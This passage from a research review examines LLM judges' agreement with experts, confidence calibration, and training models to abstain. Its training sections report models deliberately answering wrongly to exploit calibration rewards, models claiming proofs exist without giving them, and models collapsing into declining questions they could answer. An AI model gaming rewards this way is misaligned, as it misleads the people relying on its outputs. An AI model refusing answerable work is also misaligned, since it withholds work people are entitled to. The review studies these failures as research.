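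This evidence covers only three scripts and one judge from 2024. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested three newer judges on 341 rubric items from answers to 15 legal research questions, using the majority view of three attorneys as the reference label. The judges' kappas were between 0.708 and 0.726, while the attorneys' own kappa with their majority was 0.644. The newer judges may be better, or checking one narrow item at a time may be easier than awarding 30 points for the use of legal provisions, but these studies can't separate the two explanations.

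The three attorneys matched their majority on 83.4% of items on average, which overstates their consensus. If all three marked every item as pass or fail, they split two to one on about half of the items, because each split still counts as two-thirds agreement.

Results are weaker and much less certain on a less standard task. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested AI judges on whether selected passages explained the outcomes of human rights cases. For most judges, the highest agreement with a legal expert was a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, but the sample of 30 documents was too small for reliable figures.

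Disagreement among experts can also make a judge look more certain than it should. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three LLM judges and three Bar Council examiners scored 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.77 among the judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Nearly all the gap came from one question, where the marking rules don't cover a correct answer that omits the decisive section of the law. On the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

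One of the disputed answers was the essay that the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, and the three judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. In a wider panel of 26 judges, 22 scored the disputed answers in or near the two more generous examiners' range, and none shared the strict examiner's reading. An evaluator that polled several judges and treated their agreement as confidence would therefore be most misled on these answers. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because nearly all of them read the rules the same way.

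### Moving a correction from one field to another

These agreement rates don't show which verdicts a judge should withhold. Finding that out requires recording the judge's confidence on items that experts have graded, which few studies do. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) both address this problem. The second uses physicians' labels and covers abstention as well as agreement. Most evidence about confidence in unfamiliar fields comes from judges on general tasks, or from models that answer specialist questions instead of grading answers.

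A hospital without labels might hope to borrow a correction from elsewhere. If a judge is overconfident on general questions, an evaluator can fit a formula that lowers its confidence there and then apply the formula to treatment plans. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited how well this works. They used two common formulas:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell(s)}{T}\right) \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } g(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\ell(s) + b\big)$$

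Here $s$ is the judge's original number, $\ell(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. With $T = 2$, temperature scaling turns 0.95 into 0.81 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. Platt scaling can also shift every number up or down. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, it turns 0.95 into 0.62 and 0.50 into 0.27.

The audit covered 13 judges and eight types of task with 40 items each, including maths, code, summaries and yes/no questions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and returned the probability $s$ that the model's answer was correct. The judges gave no separate verdict, so $s$ is not the probability that a verdict is right. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another. With eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks, they ran 448 such transfers. They repeated these with answers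 from a second model, and added four more judges and then Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original answers, for a total of 1,176.

For comparison, they also fitted corrections using 16 labelled items from the new task. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score. The table gives results for the eight main judges.

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate, second model's answers |
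|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Afrin and Shihab highlight that the harm rate is 0.09 with a correction fitted on 16 local labels and 0.34 with one fitted elsewhere, but the two corrections also use different formulas. When both use Platt scaling, local labels reduce the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. When both use temperature scaling, local labels reduce it only from 0.13 to 0.09, which is well within the margin of error.

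Platt scaling probably transfers poorly to new tasks because its shift reflects how many answers were correct in the task it was fitted on. In a fifth of the fits, the slope $a$ was almost zero, so the formula returned nearly the same number for every item. That number may suit a task where 80% of the answers are right, but it will be badly wrong for one where 30% are.

Even the best correction in the table barely beats a judge that always reports 0.5. It lowers the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, while reporting 0.5 for every item would score 0.25. Neither formula improves how the judges' confidence ranks items when the slope is positive, and the average AUROC was only 0.61. An evaluator could make these judges less overconfident with 16 labels, but would still have little basis for choosing which items to decline.

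Borrowed corrections were riskier for the stronger judges. For the four extra judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, borrowed Platt corrections raised the Brier score from 0.232 by an average of 0.052, while corrections fitted on 16 local labels lowered it by the same average amount and never made it worse. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that borrowed corrections may become less useful as judges improve.

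### Why unlabelled items can't settle it

The judge's Brier score on the 16 labelled items from the new task was a better predictor of which transfers would fail than the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the two tasks in the share of answers that are correct. This was true for both models' answers. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 for the first model's answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 for the second's.

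The accuracy gap is a weak guide to calibration because two fields can have the same share of correct answers but different relationships between confidence and correctness. Suppose that in each field a judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. In cardiology, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In metabolic medicine, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct, so every probability is off by 0.5. The accuracy gap is still zero, because half the answers are correct in both fields.

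Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new field using only unlabelled items from it, however much labelled data it has from elsewhere. The proof needs just one kind of item:

1. Suppose every item in the new field looks the same to the method and gets the same number from the judge, say 0.9.
2. In one possible world, 25% of these answers are correct. In another, 75% are.
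3. The unlabelled items are identical in both worlds, so the method must return the same corrected number, $q$, in both.
4. Its error is $|q - 0.25|$ in one world and $|q - 0.75|$ in the other. These add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

Returning 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 in both worlds, and any other number gives a larger error in one of them. More unlabelled items wouldn't help, however many there were, because they wouldn't show which world the judge is in.

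The proof does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the new field. One is *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to the labelled items that most resemble the new ones. It works if the two fields have some similar items and those items have the same chance of being correct in both. In the audit, a simple classifier could usually tell two tasks apart perfectly from the wording of the questions, so there was almost no overlap, and importance weighting did no better than ordinary Platt scaling. Another method assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed, and estimates the new share from the judge's unlabelled scores. It made the average Brier score worse and caused harm in 49% of transfers.

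Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that can prove a correction borrowed from another task has failed. With 1,024 labels from each of the old and new tasks, it detected only 13% of the failures. With 16 it detected none, so an evaluator with only a few labels should use them to fit a correction for the new task.

The proof applies to any field, but the harm rates may not hold in medicine or law. All eight tasks were general benchmarks, most of the judges were small, and models with about a billion parameters wrote the answers. Automatic rules, not experts, labelled the items, and a small language model decided the borderline cases for two tasks. Maths and dialogue summaries also differ more than cardiology and metabolic medicine do, so corrections might transfer better within medicine. But expert labels are noisier than answer keys, so 16 of them would be less informative.

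### When confidence stops ranking

Correcting a judge's confidence can only help if the judge is still generally more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Studies of models that answer questions suggest that this is only sometimes true in specialist fields.

In law, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the correct holding, the rule a court's decision established. When none of the options was correct, the model could abstain, but it picked one anyway 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Declining whenever its confidence was below 0.90 still removed enough of these wrong picks to match a specialised model used as a check. So the confidence was useful, but an evaluator needs labelled legal questions to find out that 0.90 works.

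*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from medicine in which no confidence threshold would help. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets and measured how well the model's confidence ranked its answers.

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Accuracy with a search every time |
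|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 | 74.6% |
| Health and biology questions | 80.8% | 0.891 | 79.4% |
| Specialist questions | 14.8% | 0.506 | 26.0% |

On the specialist questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It got only about 74 of them right, so the AUROC could be off by about 0.07 either way, but even 0.58 would be of little use. She and colleagues tried five ways of measuring confidence on 200 of these questions, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. When they asked the model the same question five times, it often gave the same wrong answer. Five methods of correcting the confidence raised the AUROC to 0.507 at best.

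She and her colleagues conclude that the judge's confidence is miscalibrated and contains no useful signal. Because it doesn't distinguish correct grades from incorrect ones, no threshold is worth setting.

Newer models have the same problem. When five of them were asked to state their confidence on the specialist questions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which got 41% of the questions right, to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus, the most accurate at 57.5%. The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the low AUROCs, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was only 0.54 on the licensing exam, where it got 96% right.

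All of these models were answering questions, so the same figures may not apply to judges. A judge without a reference answer seems likely to have similar trouble, since *No Free Labels* found that judges are least reliable on questions they can't answer themselves. With a good reference answer, the judge mostly has to compare two texts, so its confidence might be much more reliable.

The result also matters for escalation, because a system that searches only when the judge is unsure will search more or less at random if the judge's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy. Searching every time was the best policy on the specialist questions, and presumably would also be best in a field where nobody has checked the judge's confidence.

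### Declining by field or by item

An evaluator can respond to this in two ways. *Declining by item* means withholding low-confidence verdicts in every field. *Declining by field* means withholding every verdict in a field where the evaluator has no labelled items, however confident the judge is.

Suppose a judge has 200 treatment plans for rare metabolic diseases to grade. It is confident about 100 and unsure about the rest, and if it graded them all, it would get 50 wrong. A wrong verdict has a loss of 1, and a declined item has a loss of 0.2 because a specialist then has to grade it. If the judge's confidence is uninformative in this field, 25 of the 50 errors are among its confident verdicts, compared with only 5 if its confidence holds.

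| Rule | Loss if confidence is uninformative | Loss if confidence holds |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Decline by item (the unsure 100) | 25 + 20 = 45 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Decline by field (all 200) | 40 | 40 |

Declining only the low-confidence items is much better than declining the whole field when the judge's confidence holds there, but worse when its confidence is uninformative. As in Chow's rule, the two policies break even when the error rate on confident verdicts equals the loss from declining, which here means 20 wrong verdicts among the 100 confident ones. Measuring that error rate requires labels from the field, so without them declining the whole field is the cautious default. If the judge is good and specialists are scarce, though, this default uses up specialists' time on items the judge could have graded.

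A few labels are often enough to choose between the two rules. Suppose a specialist grades 16 of the confident plans, chosen at random, and the evaluator switches to declining by item if the judge got at most one of them wrong. A judge with a 5% error rate passes this check about 81% of the time, and a judge with a 25% error rate passes about 6% of the time. The labels add little work because, under the cautious default, the specialist would have graded those plans anyway. But 16 labels are too few to establish that the error rate is no higher than 5%, which takes at least 59 confident verdicts without a mistake.

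*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested five models that answer questions about medical images, using GPT-5-mini as the judge that supplied the labels. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, chosen without any labels, let the error rate exceed 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

They then looked for a single threshold for all five models that would certify an error rate of at most 20%. On a set of radiology questions, using 1,000 local labels to set the threshold for an existing confidence probe certified 6.8% of answers. Using half the labels to train a new probe and the other half to set its threshold certified 37.6%. For one of the models on its own, with 500 labels, setting the existing probe's threshold worked better, certifying 48.7% of answers compared with 5.1% for a new probe. On pathology images, setting thresholds alone certified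 no answers, while retraining with 2,500 labels certified 11.4%. No common threshold could certify a 10% error rate on any of the image sets.

A field can move from one rule to the other once someone has done this work. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians at two Mayo Clinic sites reviewed 1,285 exchanges in which an AI system answered patients' questions about their surgery. The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.852. The hospital now has evidence for using this judge on this kind of question and labelled items for setting a threshold, but no evidence about the judge's verdicts on metabolic medicine.

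Declining by field also requires someone to decide what a field is. A plan for treating pneumonia in a patient with a rare metabolic disease belongs to two fields, and an evaluator with labels only for pneumonia should probably decline to grade it. The boundary may also be between criteria instead of diseases. The judge of eye-care answers could reasonably grade accuracy, where it agreed well with the specialist, and leave completeness to a human.

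## Training a judge to decline

In the methods described so far, the judge grades every item and a separate rule determines which verdicts to keep. Another option is to train the judge itself to decline.

Developers often train judges to give a verdict rather than decline. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, and that can run checks before deciding. In its training, an "unresolved" output gets the lowest reward, below a wrong verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that picks the better of two answers. The judge earns 4 points for picking the right one and loses 8 if a program can't read its verdict. Any readable verdict, right or wrong, scores higher than an unreadable one. If the judge wrote "I can't tell", the program would presumably treat it as unreadable. These penalties stop a judge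 from leaving its work unfinished, but they also teach it to guess rather than give no verdict.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to prefer responses that decline to answer when the supplied documents don't settle the question. The reward models still score every response, so they don't learn to decline to grade.

Most of the experiments below trained question-answering models, not judges. This matters because a guess at "pass or fail" is right about half the time, while a guess at a date is nearly always wrong.

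### Marking the judge's own mistakes

The simplest approach is to find out where the judge errs and train it to say "unsure" there. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this with answering models:

1. Ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with the key.
2. Write out the correct answer to every question. Add "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
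3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
4. When the model answers a new question, ask whether it is sure, and read the probability that it continues with "sure".

For a judge, the question would be a treatment plan and the answer would be a verdict. If specialists failed a plan that the judge had passed, the training example would read "Fail. I am unsure." Because the example includes a verdict, the judge still learns to give one, and the evaluator can compare the probability of "sure" with a threshold. Training the judge to write "I don't know" instead of a verdict would provide neither the verdict nor that probability.

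*R-Tuning* compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using two sets of questions. It measured average precision, which is high when a model's right answers have the highest confidence. The method did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. Seven of those gains were under 2.5 points, and the other three, all for the largest model, were between 10 and 17. Both losses came on topics the training questions didn't cover, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points and the 3-billion one lost 1.3. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains don't all come from better confidence estimates.

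Asking once would work badly for a judge. If a judge guesses on 100 of the plans, it gets about 50 right by luck and is then trained to be sure about those. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as "unsure", which generally gave a better ranking. That would catch a judge's guesses, but not a mistake it makes all ten times. Comparing several verdicts on each item with the reference label would catch both.

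The marks also go out of date, since they record the mistakes of the judge as it was before training.

### Rewarding a judge for declining

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring whatever the judge currently does. A common choice is a reward with three values:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge declines} \\ -L & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \end{cases}$$

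If a verdict has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - L(1-p)$. Giving it beats declining when this is above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty built into training. The threshold is 0.5 for $L = 1$ and 0.75 for $L = 3$.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Expected reward, $L = 1$ | Expected reward, $L = 3$ | Reward for declining |
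|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Several studies of answering models use a penalty of $L = 1$. A judge that chooses between pass and fail needs a penalty well above 1, because its confidence in the likelier verdict is always at least 0.5.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained answering models with this reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty, using hard problems from the MATH dataset. Some of these shares are approximate because I derived them from the reported error, accuracy and abstention rates.

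| Penalty $L$ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and about one right answer in a hundred. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per hundred questions but also about 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error is at least seven times as bad as losing a right answer.

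On logic puzzles, a smaller model learned to decline selectively. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%.

Each of these models has its threshold built in, so a hospital that later wants fewer errors has to train another one. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that read the penalty from the prompt. It declined only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and it did worse than the separate models.

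### Rewarding honest confidence

A judge could instead give a verdict and a confidence on every item, and earn more when the confidence is accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained answering models this way. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for being right:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

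$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when the confidence equals the true probability, so reporting that probability gives the highest average reward. If a verdict has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 1.0 earns 0.40 and reporting 0.5 earns 0.45. With honest confidence the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the judge also gains by choosing the verdict most likely to be right.

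The Brier score alone would give a judge no reason to pick the right verdict, because the judge would earn as much for "fail, 10% confident" as for "pass, 90% confident". On a scale of 1 to 10, it could earn even more by giving an excellent plan a 1 and reporting zero confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models that answer questions sometimes exploit such rewards by answering wrongly on purpose. They prove that adding a reward for correctness, as RLCR does, removes this incentive.

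The RLCR reward is an average of rescaled three-valued rewards with different penalties. Suppose the trainer draws a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each item. If the judge's confidence $c$ is below $t$, it declines and earns 0. Otherwise, a right verdict earns $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one earns $-2t$, which is the three-valued reward with $L = t/(1-t)$, multiplied by $2(1-t)$. Averaged over all thresholds, a right verdict earns $2c - c^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, as in RLCR. Training with RLCR therefore covers every penalty, and the evaluator can choose the threshold after training.

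Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Reward | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
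| RLCR | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration was excellent on the kind of question used in training and much worse on other kinds, but answers given higher confidence still tended to be correct more often. If judges behave the same way, an evaluator could use the trained confidence in a new field but would need labelled items from that field to set the threshold for declining.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, with less noise. This suits a judge that returns only probabilities for "pass" and "fail". A judge that writes out its reasoning first would probably still need reinforcement learning, because the reference label doesn't specify what the reasoning should be.

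### Telling the model about the penalty

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt takes less work than training a model to decline, but it had little effect when Mohamadi and colleagues tested it on 11 leading models of the 2025 generation. The questions covered school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed the models to decline and set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and answered more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either figure. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that declines everything scores 0.

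These models were answering questions, not judging, and newer judges may follow such instructions better. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, never named a winner when criteria conflicted once its prompt gave it a rule for declining. But a judge can apply that rule by finding a conflict in the text, while taking a penalty into account requires it to estimate its own chance of being wrong.

A model can also identify a problem and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested question-answering models on questions that lacked an essential fact. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions raised the share that Qwen3-30B declined from 21.1% to 63.6%. Yet the model identified the missing fact in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases. Xu's judges similarly took sides on claims even though they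 could identify the conflicting evidence when asked.

Gu and colleagues train models to state whether a question is answerable before solving it, and to stop if it isn't. After this training, the models declined in nearly every case where they detected something missing.

Their reward wouldn't cover every reason for declining, though. It gives 1 for declining an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, 0 for answering a complete one incorrectly, and -1 for declining a complete one. A judge trained this way would learn to decline when the kidney results are missing, but to guess when it has the results and doesn't know the safe dose.

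### Why a model can end up declining everything

Choosing the penalty is harder than it looks from the formula. Suppose a judge is given equal numbers of easy and hard plans, and is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 50% of the time on the hard ones. The evaluator sets $L = 3$, which gives a threshold of 0.75.

| Behaviour | Average reward per plan |
|---|---|
| Grade everything | −0.20 |
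| Decline everything | 0 |
| Grade only the easy plans | 0.30 |

The judge should grade only the easy plans. But declining everything already earns more than grading everything, and it is simpler to learn because the judge doesn't have to tell easy plans from hard ones. Declining everything earns more whenever the threshold is higher than the judge's average accuracy $a$. This is the same as $L$ being above $a/(1-a)$, which here is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

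Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the critical value on a small answering model that got 70.1% of grade-school maths problems right. With a penalty of about 0.6, a quarter of the critical value, the model ended up declining 1% to 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, four times the critical value, it declined at least 99%. In a single run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the critical value, it kept answering most problems. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training also makes the model more accurate, so it can become accurate enough to keep answering under a penalty that was slightly too high at first, provided it still answers often enough to learn.

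*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model that stops answering can get stuck. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of several responses to the same item. If the model answers with probability 1% and the trainer samples eight responses, all eight will be declines 92% of the time. They then all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the item. More generally, if $g$ is the probability of answering, the learning signal for whether to answer is proportional to $g(1-g)$, which is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $g$ is 0.01.

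Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back toward that model shrinks by the same factor.

The researchers confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an answering model, by training it on a mix of questions where answering every one would lose points overall. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it was declining questions it could still answer correctly. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the losses on those questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

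In the treatment-plan example, the average reward rises from −0.20 to 0 as the judge stops grading, so the training curve would look like progress.

The collapse isn't always permanent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed by step 10 but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 but only 10% by step 300. One trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining everything.

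GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes the penalty for wrong verdicts harder to control. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses decline and one gives a wrong verdict. After the division, the wrong verdict scores $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A right verdict in its place would score about +2.65. Once the judge rarely gives verdicts, it learns as if the penalty were 1, whatever its actual value. Mohamadi and colleagues, and Bottman and Oblomkov, both used versions of GRPO without this division.

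### Ways to keep the model answering

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline from training. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, with a reward much like RLCR's, and the evaluator applies a threshold only when using the model. Because the model always reports a number, it always gets a learning signal. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. RLCR weights them equally, which leaves almost no incentive to improve on questions where the model is nearly always wrong.

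This raised coverage from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mix of questions that had made the smaller model stop answering. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, though in a single run. In both cases, a linear probe supplied the confidence score, so the results don't show that a percentage written by the model would work as well.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the value of declining to the difficulty of the question. It starts from the three-valued reward with $L = 1$ and calculates $\hat p$, the share of attempted answers that are right. It then adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the training signal for declining. If a model gives two right answers and four wrong ones and declines twice, $\hat p$ is 1/3, and declining gets a bonus of 1/3. If it gives five right answers and one wrong one, declining gets a penalty of 2/3.

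The adjustment comes after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because changing the reward itself would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the signal for the rare right answers. In a test of that alternative, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. It beat the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 test sets, but if the two were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well about a third of the time by chance. Each result also comes from only one training run. The adjustment can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again, because $\hat p$ is undefined when all the responses decline. It also leaves the threshold at 0.5, so a pass-or-fail judge would need a version with a larger penalty. For a penalty of $L$, the same reasoning gives $L - (1+L)\hat p$, but the experiments cover only $L = 1$.

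Training can also start with a mild penalty and increase it once the model has become more accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule like this on logic proofs, where models had an incentive to claim a proof existed without giving one. In three runs, models that began with generous rewards for checkable answers stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

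They also trained two small models to judge whether Python programs were correct, a task much closer to grading. A judge earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", with no check, and a larger one for answering "buggy", but only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. Before this training, the judges called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. When attempts to show a bug earned an average of three times the reward for saying "correct", those shares dropped to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100. When attempts earned an average of twice the reward, the shares ended at 79% and 78%.

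In another run, the researchers trained one of the judges only on buggy programs. By step 30, it didn't label any correct program as correct. Neither verdict is a way of declining, but a judge could similarly start declining gradable items if it trains mostly on ungradable ones or is rewarded too much for declining them.

### Training on whether the evidence is sufficient

The task in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) is closer to a judge's decision to decline. The model had to decide whether the evidence in an analysis supported its causal claim. A judge has to make much the same decision before it can grade a treatment plan, although the model in this paper wasn't grading another model's output. The flawed analyses had problems such as confounding (a third factor that explains the result) or survivorship (data only on the cases that lasted). The prompt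 included an instruction to act on the analysis but no question about whether the claim held.

Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples, then used reinforcement learning with another language model supplying the reward. Yin trained a control version the same way, but with the claims and answers scrambled so that they no longer matched. Yin tested each version on 40 flawed analyses and up to 281 sound claims.

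| Model | Correctly turned down flawed analyses | Wrongly turned down sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | 8.9% |
| A general reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on evidence | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on scrambled pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model named the specific flaw in each analysis and rarely rejected sound claims, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything. When explicitly asked whether the claim held, the original model already got 75% to 85% right. Much of the gain therefore came from getting the model to use this existing skill without a reminder.

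The results depend on the rater. The automatic rater, the same model that had supplied the training reward, rated 56.2% of the scrambled version's responses correct. In two blind rating sessions, which hid the version that had written each response, the figure was 5.0%. The automatic rater probably gave credit for turning an analysis down without checking whether the stated reason was relevant. Relying on its ratings would have made training on nonsense look partly successful.

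Yin used the blind ratings for the flawed analyses, but the raters were language models, and Yin didn't record which ones. The raters agreed on all 160 responses, but that agreement is less reassuring if both sessions used the same model. The figures for sound claims come from the automatic rater, with blind checks on only a few. All but five of the 281 sound claims also resembled the training examples.

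Fine-tuning on examples alone reached 100% on the flawed analyses, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning added anything. None of the versions learned to check figures or calculations. A judge trained this way might notice that a plan omits the kidney results but still miss an error in the dose calculation.

### Leaving the decision outside the model

The strongest argument against this training is that a threshold applied outside the model may work just as well. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the same coverage in models that answer questions.

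TruthRL, which uses the three-valued reward with $L = 1$, made fewer errors than the original model with an outside threshold. But when the threshold used a good measure of confidence, the two were equally good at picking which questions to decline. In both cases, the original model would have got about 84% of the declined questions wrong, so TruthRL's advantage came from giving more right answers.

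So the researchers trained models only to be accurate, then fitted a probe to their activations and had the models decline when the probe's confidence fell below a threshold. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than *R-Tuning*'s, and 9.4 lower than that of a third method, UCPO. The probe method beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But an evaluator can change the probe's threshold at any time, while TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

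Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence less informative, so the evaluator has to fit the probe after training, not before.

Other results are less favourable to outside control. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when an answering model was right. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as RLCR, but on the six other question sets its AUROC was 0.58, compared with RLCR's 0.68. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, whenever errors were penalised, a model trained to decline scored higher than an RLCR-style model with a threshold.

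*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches using Qwen3-14B. The first, training the answering model to decline, gave no consistent gain over 12 runs, though each run used only 504 questions. The second used 8,000 labelled answers to train a copy of the model to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. This copy is in effect a judge that works without a reference answer. Compared with using the original model's calibrated confidence, it raised coverage (the share of questions answered) on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

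The researchers then used the judge on a different set of questions, NQ-Open, without recalibrating it. The judge still beat the original confidence, but the system would have scored higher by declining everything.

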